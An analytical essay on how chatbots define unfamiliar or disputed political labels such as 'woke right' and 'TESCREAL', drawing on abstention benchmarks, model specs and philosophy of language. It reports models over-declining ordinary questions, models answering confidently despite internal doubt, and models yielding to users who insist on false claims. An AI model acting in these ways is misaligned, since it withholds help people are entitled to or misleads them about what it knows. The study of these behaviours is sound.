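AbstentionBench has over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, including ones that have no known answer, contain a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. It counts "I don't know," caveats and partial answers as abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that size had almost no effect on abstention. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often gave a definite answer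 even after their reasoning expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that a reasoning model's internal state can indicate that a problem is unsolvable even when its output does not.

Both kinds of model did better when the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) described when to abstain. But that study tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and o1.

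The best available scores for current models come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and the humanities. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so guessing raises the expected score when a model's confidence is above 50%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% wrongly, and gave a partial answer or none to the other 9%. It therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it did not get right.

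Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. The lowest is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon, so a leading model can learn to decline when it does not know. But a low rate is not good evidence of how much a model knows: LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, scores 8%, presumably because it declines most questions. Newer models also do not always abstain more. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 beat its predecessor on an earlier version of the test but answered more often when it was unsure, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%.

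### Made-up terms

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) comes closer to the case of a rare political label by testing whether models admit that they don't recognize terms that don't exist. Jung and Gonen built 62,411 such terms and names by recombining pieces of real ones, then discarded any that appeared in an open collection of 3.4 billion documents. Most of the terms sound medical, scientific or legal, but the names include invented elections and social conflicts, such as the "Dock Hill miners' strike."

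When the researchers asked six small models whether a term existed, the models treated it as real 16.2% of the time, compared with 33.4% when the researchers asked what it meant, which assumes that it exists. Overall rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Jung and Gonen report that leading models fail too, especially when the question presumes that the term is real.

People who look up a label almost always ask what it means, so a developer could have the model check whether it recognizes the word before defining it. The researchers asked these two questions separately, so it isn't known how much combining them would help.

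Tom's Guide's *I invented a fake idiom to test AI chatbots* reports how three chatbots responded when asked to define "I've got ketchup in my pocket and mustard up my sleeve." ChatGPT described it as a saying popular with Gen Z. Gemini said it wasn't a standard idiom but suggested a meaning, and Claude said it wasn't an established expression and declined to define it. One question doesn't show which chatbot is generally most reliable.

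Chatbots can become more likely to accept a false claim when the user insists on it. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes a study in which researchers asked five chatbots about nonexistent scenes in well-known films and novels. When the researchers insisted in a follow-up message that the scenes were real, agreement with the false claim rose by 28%.

### Labels newer than the training data

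A model without web search can't tell a label coined after its knowledge cutoff from a made-up one. Claude's reply about the idiom was right only because the writer had invented it. A model trained before 2023 would have been wrong to give the same reply about "TESCREAL." "I don't recognize this term" would have been accurate in both cases. Invented-term tests are likely to reward "this term doesn't exist" just as much, so they could teach models to deny that new words exist.

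A model can also mistake a new use of a label for an older one. For example, it might give only Barnette's older sense of "woke right." This error is harder to catch than a guess because the training data contains real evidence for the older meaning, so the model's confidence could be high and its answers consistent.

AbstentionBench includes questions whose answers have changed since a model's cutoff. Models that answered more of the ordinary questions in that set correctly tended to be worse at abstaining on the outdated ones. Those were older models, but there is no obvious reason why knowing more would help a model recognize that a word had changed its meaning after the cutoff.

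Farquhar and colleagues suggest using high semantic entropy to trigger a search. This should catch many unknown terms, but it would miss an outdated meaning that the model gives every time. A safer rule is to search whenever a user asks about a political label that the model doesn't recognize or that came into use within the last few years, however confident the model is. The model should also search if the user says they have just seen the word somewhere. The study of films made the insistent user wrong by design, but a user who insists that a new label exists may well be right.

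Under the scoring formula, it makes sense to search even when the model is fairly confident. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, answering at 80% confidence is worth 0.2 points. If a search raised the chance of being right to 95%, the answer would be worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 points. The search would be worthwhile unless the penalty for the delay was more than 0.6 points. These numbers are invented, but web search did help a great deal in the Korean tests of new words. A search can still return only one side's pages, so the model would also need the kind of search plan described earlier.

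### When models decline too often

Abstaining more reduces errors. In *KGHaluBench*, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each identified the subject of 38.8% of the questions. Llama declined to answer more of the rest, so it was wrong 30.0% of the time, compared with 58.7% for Gemma.

However, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions in that benchmark, and a reference tool that declined so often would not be much use. Jung and Gonen found that models that abstained more on invented terms also tended to abstain more on real ones.

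A model might also decline to explain a political label because the term is disputed rather than unfamiliar. If a model can name Torres, list the seven ideologies and summarize Brennan's objection, it knows a good deal about "TESCREAL," so answering "I don't know" would be false.

These benchmarks count abstentions but don't measure how readers respond to them. Some readers may ignore a brief warning and remember only the definition that follows it, while others may dismiss the whole answer. Someone who gets a bare "I don't know" about a political label will probably search for the label online and may find mostly partisan pages.

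*KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention," in which the model tells users how to find reliable information. A model that can't search could say that it doesn't recognize the label and give its training cutoff date. It could then suggest looking for the text that introduced the label and for a response from the people the label describes.

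## How should a model present a definition that people dispute?

If a model says only that a label is "complex and controversial", its answer is ambiguous. The phrase could mean any of four things, and each calls for a different response from the reader.

| What the model could say | When this would be true of "TESCREAL" | What would help the reader |
|---|---|---|
| I don't know this term. | The training data ended before 2023. | Any good explanation of it |
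| My information may be old. | The training data ended in the summer of 2023, before Brennan's reply. | A newer source |
| The facts are disputed. | People doubt the claim that the seven ideologies have roots in eugenics. | Historical evidence |
| The meaning is disputed. | Torres has defined "TESCREAList" both strictly and loosely. | Knowing who uses which definition, and why |

If a model has never seen a label and calls it controversial, it is inventing a controversy. If a model's answer describes a label only as "disputed", readers may think the facts are in doubt when the argument is about a word.

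A model's confidence also means something different in the last case. A model could assign a 95% probability to the claim that Lindsay defines "woke right" in a certain way. But a 95% probability that his definition is the right one is hard to interpret unless someone first says what the definition is for.

People can dispute a label in more than one way. For example, they give different accounts of who first used "woke right," which is a question of fact, and they also disagree about whom it fits, which is mostly a question of meaning.

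### Arguing about a word by using it

The philosophers Plunkett and Sundell (2013) argue in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* that many disputes about meaning are real disagreements, not misunderstandings that a dictionary would clear up. In one of their examples, Oscar and Callie taste the same chili, and Oscar says it's spicy while Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes but have different thresholds for "spicy," so each says something true by their own standard.

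Oscar and Callie each also push for their own standard by using the word as they do, and this matters because cooks who agree that a dish is spicy will stop adding spice. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which people argue about how to use a word by using it in competing ways, usually without saying so. On their account, two people disagree when accepting one person's view requires something incompatible with what accepting the other's requires. "We should call this chili spicy" and "we should not call it spicy" conflict in this way, even if everything Oscar and Callie said aloud was true.

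One political example is the dispute over whether waterboarding is torture. One speaker follows the United Nations, which defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to get information or to punish. The other follows a former practice of the US Justice Department, which required pain on the level of death, organ failure or lasting damage to a significant body function. The two can agree on exactly what interrogators do to a prisoner and still disagree about something important, because laws and moral rules forbid whatever counts as torture.

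Much of the argument over "woke right" is about what the term means. Dillon uses it for people who scapegoat Jews, elites or globalists as a hidden oppressor. The podcaster Dave Smith told The New York Sun that it better fits supporters of Israel such as Ben Shapiro because, he said, they see antisemitism everywhere, much as the woke left sees racism. Dillon and Smith could agree about everything Shapiro has said and still disagree about whether the label fits him.

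Sometimes people propose a different term. A commenter on Lindsay's podcast page at New Discourses asked why Lindsay didn't just say "the gnostic right." The Chronicles author prefers "JQ Right," short for "Jewish Question," which covers the antisemites but leaves out the author's own kind of conservative. Blaze News asked Dillon whether people who use left-wing methods are simply leftists, and Dillon replied that their methods come from the left but their goals do not.

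A model could take this analysis too far and tell the user that Lindsay and Hazony are only using a word differently. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that people can disagree about values while using every word the same way, and can negotiate a word's meaning when no values are at stake. Plunkett and Sundell also distinguish what a dispute is about from why people have it. Here the motive is fairly clear, and a good answer would mention that people are fighting over who belongs in the conservative movement. Hazony says that the label makes members of the anti-woke coalition despise one another, and another target, the broadcaster Auron MacIntyre, thinks that it is partly meant to weaken Vice President JD Vance before the next presidential election.

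Parts of the dispute are also factual. One of Dillon's seven questions is whether a person claims that an identity group secretly controls everything, and anyone can check that by reading what the person has written. The model should answer such questions from the evidence and say "people define this differently" only about the parts that evidence can't settle.

If Plunkett and Sundell are right, stating a definition in one's own voice also promotes it. A model that tells millions of users what the woke right "is" would therefore be taking part in the dispute over the term, whether or not its developer wants it to.

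### What developers and editors ask for

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic lists principles for how its Claude models should handle political topics. Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, stay factually accurate, and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones where possible. It should present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should also be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in terms that side would recognize and support.

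These principles need some adapting for contested labels. Neutral wording is sensible, given how far loaded terms shifted models' answers in POLI-SHIFT, but a model can't explain "woke right" without using the phrase. The principle about consensus mentions facts and morals but not meanings, though a developer could easily add them.

The Ideological Turing Test is the most useful principle here. The model should explain what Lindsay means by "woke right" in a way Lindsay would accept, and explain Hazony's objection in a way Hazony would accept. This is possible even in a heated dispute. American Reformer, which calls the phrase empty, begins its criticism by quoting an explanation of wokeness from Shenvi, who defends the phrase.

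Anthropic's character training also aims to make Claude answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. That is a poor check for bias on the labels discussed here. "Woke right" is mostly a quarrel among people who oppose the woke left, so an answer could show no preference between left and right and still favor Lindsay over Hazony. "TESCREAL" doesn't divide people neatly by party either.

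OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in a version from early 2025, which include assuming "an objective point of view" and presenting perspectives "from any point of an opinion spectrum." That version also prohibited steering users by selectively emphasizing or omitting key perspectives, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. The ban on selective omission is the most relevant to definitions, because it would rule out an account of TESCREAL that is calmly worded and would pass a fact-check but leaves out a key perspective.

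In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). In the new version, honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). A vague hedge conflicts with both values because the user doesn't learn what the model is unsure of and has no options to choose between.

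Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version close to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do in hard cases. Contested labels are hard cases, since a model told to be objective still has to decide whether "smear" is an objective description of "woke right."

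Wikipedia gives its editors more specific advice. Its style guide tells them to avoid value-laden labels such as "cult" and "terrorist" unless reliable sources widely use them, and in that case to say in the text who uses them. It also advises editors to describe a controversy instead of calling something "controversial". Under a separate guideline, an article about a new term needs sources that discuss the term, not just use it. This last rule would help a model a great deal, because fifty articles that call someone a TESCREAList show that critics use the word, while Brennan's reply and the Religion News Service report discuss whether it is a good one.

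Wikipedia also asks editors to give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. This rule works well for "democracy," but for a rare label it has the same weakness as matching retrieved pages to the whole collection.

The Associated Press faced the opposite problem in 2016 with "alt-right," a self-description. It told its journalists not to use the term without defining it, because the name might make supporters' beliefs sound more acceptable than they were. Self-descriptions can mislead as much as insults do, so a model shouldn't treat a group's own account as neutral. That account is reliable evidence of what the group wants people to think it believes, and often of what it actually believes.

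### What Paired Prompts measures

Anthropic tests its models' political even-handedness with a method called Paired Prompts. Each pair asks for help with the same divisive topic from opposing sides, such as one request to defend the Democrats' health policy and another to defend the Republicans'. In November 2025, Anthropic reported results for 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures:

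- even-handedness, meaning whether both answers in a pair are similarly deep, engaged and well supported
- opposing perspectives, meaning whether an answer acknowledges the other side
- refusals, meaning whether the model declines to help

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The gaps among the top four are too small to matter. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because the Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their developers' standing instructions, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic notes that such instructions can change the results noticeably.

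Anthropic used its own model, Sonnet, to grade Claude, which is a reason for some suspicion. But two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude, and when GPT-5 graded a sample of the answers, it agreed with Sonnet on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. Agreement doesn't prove that the grades are right, since both models could miss the same problems.

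These models are now outdated, and the test doesn't show whether a model defines labels fairly. Suppose a tester uses a pair of prompts to ask a model for one essay arguing that the woke right threatens conservatism and another arguing that "woke right" is a smear. If the essays are equally good, the model gets full marks for even-handedness. But it might still answer "What is the woke right?" with only Lindsay's definition.

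The measure of opposing perspectives is a little more relevant to disputed definitions. Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 46%, so even its answers mostly didn't acknowledge the other side. This is less serious than it seems, because many of the prompts asked for one-sided writing. For definitions, however, the measure could reward vague answers, because it is based on qualifications, caveats and expressions of uncertainty, which an answer can include without explaining what anybody thinks.

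### Three answers to "What is the woke right?"

Here are three invented answers. The first closely follows the account of Lindsay and Lindsay's allies:

> The woke right is a broad coalition of radical right-wingers who claim to be conservative but act like the woke left. They believe that a hidden ruling class oppresses whites, Christians and men, and they want to band together and take power for their own group.

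This answer is clear, and someone who had just come across the phrase in one of Lindsay's posts could follow the post after reading it. But it states as fact that such a coalition exists, which is much of what people dispute. A reader would not learn that critics coined the phrase or that most of the people they describe with it reject the label.

The next answer avoids taking a side by saying almost nothing:

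> People use "woke right" to mean different things. Some consider it a useful description, while others reject it.

Every sentence in this answer would still be true if "woke right" were replaced with "TESCREAL" or "neoliberal," so the answer contains no information specific to this label. It also leaves unclear whether people dispute the facts or the meaning. It is arguably worse than the one-sided answer, from which the reader at least learns what one camp means.

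The last answer says who uses the phrase, about whom, and what those people reply:

> "Woke right" is a label for people on the right who, its users say, behave like the woke left by seeing their own group, such as whites or Christians, as the victim of a hidden power and organizing around that grievance. The writer James Lindsay did the most to popularize it in 2024, though others had used it earlier, sometimes with another meaning. Both liberals and conservatives use it. Their targets range from antisemitic commentators to national conservatives such as Yoram Hazony, who says the label leaves no legitimate position between liberals and fascists. Other targets call it an empty insult. Almost nobody applies the label to themselves, and its users disagree about who fits it. Most writing about it is opinion by people involved in the argument, so this summary may miss other views.

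This is the best of the three, though it depends on judgments a model could easily get wrong. It describes Lindsay as popularizing the phrase rather than coining it, because the sources conflict. The New York Sun says Crenshaw used it first, in 2022. The linguist John McWhorter also dates its frequent use to 2022, according to The Week's *How the woke right gained power in the US*.

Even the short sentence about liberals and conservatives touches on the dispute. The Blaze News article blames the label on "liberal interlopers," but its editors later added a note that Dillon is a lifelong conservative who supports Trump. The American Mind's *The Specter of the “Woke Right”* also presents the phrase as one that liberals use against the right. A model that copied this description of the label's users would repeat the case that the label's targets make against them.

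The answer could also mention people who belong to neither camp. UnHerd's *Has the Right gone woke?* (2024) argues that name-calling and ostracism are typical of any ill-disciplined online tribe that feels it is losing, including Scottish nationalists and Taylor Swift fans. On this view, the behavior is real but not especially right-wing or "woke". This is worth adding if a user asks whether the comparison holds up, but unnecessary if they only want to know what the phrase means.

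### Length, insults and silence

One objection to the attributed answer is that it takes about 130 words to answer a five-word question. Many users want one sentence, and may skip the rest of a longer answer. But most of the benefit fits into 37 words:

> "Woke right" is a label that writers such as James Lindsay apply to people on the right who, they say, build their politics on group grievance as the woke left does. Most of its targets reject it.

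This leaves out the history, Hazony's argument and the warning about sources, which the model can supply if the user asks. It should keep the meaning, who uses the label and the fact that its targets reject it. If space is short, the model should cut details before attribution, since "they say" adds only two words.

Others may object that carefully explaining an insult makes it seem legitimate. Matthew Peterson, the editor in chief of Blaze Media, told Blaze News that there was no need to deny being "woke right" because the term has little meaning beyond a slur. If a chatbot defines the phrase neatly, it may seem to imply that the phrase describes a real position that people might need to deny.

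Dictionaries define many insults without endorsing them, by labeling the word as an insult and saying whom people use it against. Refusing to explain a disputed term wouldn't stop people from using it. Some insults also become ordinary names. "Tory" once meant an Irish outlaw, and British Conservatives now use it for themselves.

The objection is stronger for naming people. Every answer that lists supposed members of the woke right ties their names to the phrase again, and the list may be wrong. In December 2024, Lindsay wrote that he had not called Vance woke right "anywhere yet," although Blaze News argues that he had implied it. A model should name only the few people needed to explain the argument, preferably ones who have replied in public, and should say who applied the label to them.

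The problem is harder when one side has written little. Hazony is articulate and easy to quote, but he speaks for national conservatives, not for everyone Lindsay calls woke right. The antisemites whom even the Chronicles author considers "woke" are a different group, and many of them post under pseudonyms. If a model presents Hazony's reply as the woke right's defense, it treats the two groups as one movement, which is what Hazony objects to.

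When a model finds no reply from a group, it can write, "I found no response to this label from present-day cosmists." The wording should describe only the search, because a few web searches can't support the broader claim that "cosmists have not responded."

### When a plain verdict is right

Attributing a label can mislead readers. "Critics describe Stormfront as white supremacist" would suggest that neutral people are undecided, when the forum's own posts leave little doubt. This is false balance, which means presenting a settled matter as an open debate. A model that has learned to attribute every label could do this constantly.

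A model should attribute a claim to the people who make it only when informed people dispute that claim. If someone whom critics call "woke right" denies that the Holocaust happened, the model should say that the denial is false. The historical evidence shows that it is false, whether or not the label fits the person.

A model need not give competing definitions equal space or respect. The United Nations definition of torture comes from a treaty that most countries have joined, while the Justice Department withdrew its much narrower definition within a few years. Presenting the two as equally accepted would mislead readers.

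A model can also give a firm answer relative to a stated definition. A person who says that Jews secretly control everything, urges others to wake up to this and wants to impose a new moral order by force meets several of Dillon's criteria, so the model can call them woke right in Dillon's sense. Lindsay's use of the label in his remark about Arby's was a mistake by his own standards, because a joke about absent fathers doesn't fit any of his published definitions.

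The case for plain verdicts also applies to the choice between definitions. Plunkett and Sundell stress that which definition of torture is better is a substantive question. Saying that people define it differently doesn't answer that question, and a definition can be bad for its purpose. For example, one that requires pain on the level of organ failure would permit much of what laws against torture are meant to prevent. If "TESCREAList" is meant to describe people who believe in the whole bundle, Torres's strict definition does this better than the loose one, which includes people who reject most of it. A model that can identify the better definition but says only that definitions vary leaves out useful information.

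A verdict on whether people should use a label at all is harder to justify, and by default a model probably shouldn't offer one. A columnist who calls "woke right" a useful term is one commentator among many, but a popular chatbot would give the same verdict to everyone who asked. OpenAI makes a related argument about instructions in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. If its models decided which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." A company that decided which political labels are legitimate would be in much the same position.

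A drawback of this default is that the model politely describes insults that deserve to be dismissed. Anthropic's principles rule out only unsolicited opinions, which seems to allow a verdict when a user asks for one, but one of the character traits Anthropic gives Claude is to discuss different perspectives on controversial topics without giving its own opinion. When a user asks whether "woke right" is a fair label, the model can still describe the comparison as strongest for people who blame a hidden ethnic enemy and much weaker for people who simply want tighter borders, and leave the user to decide whether one phrase should cover both.
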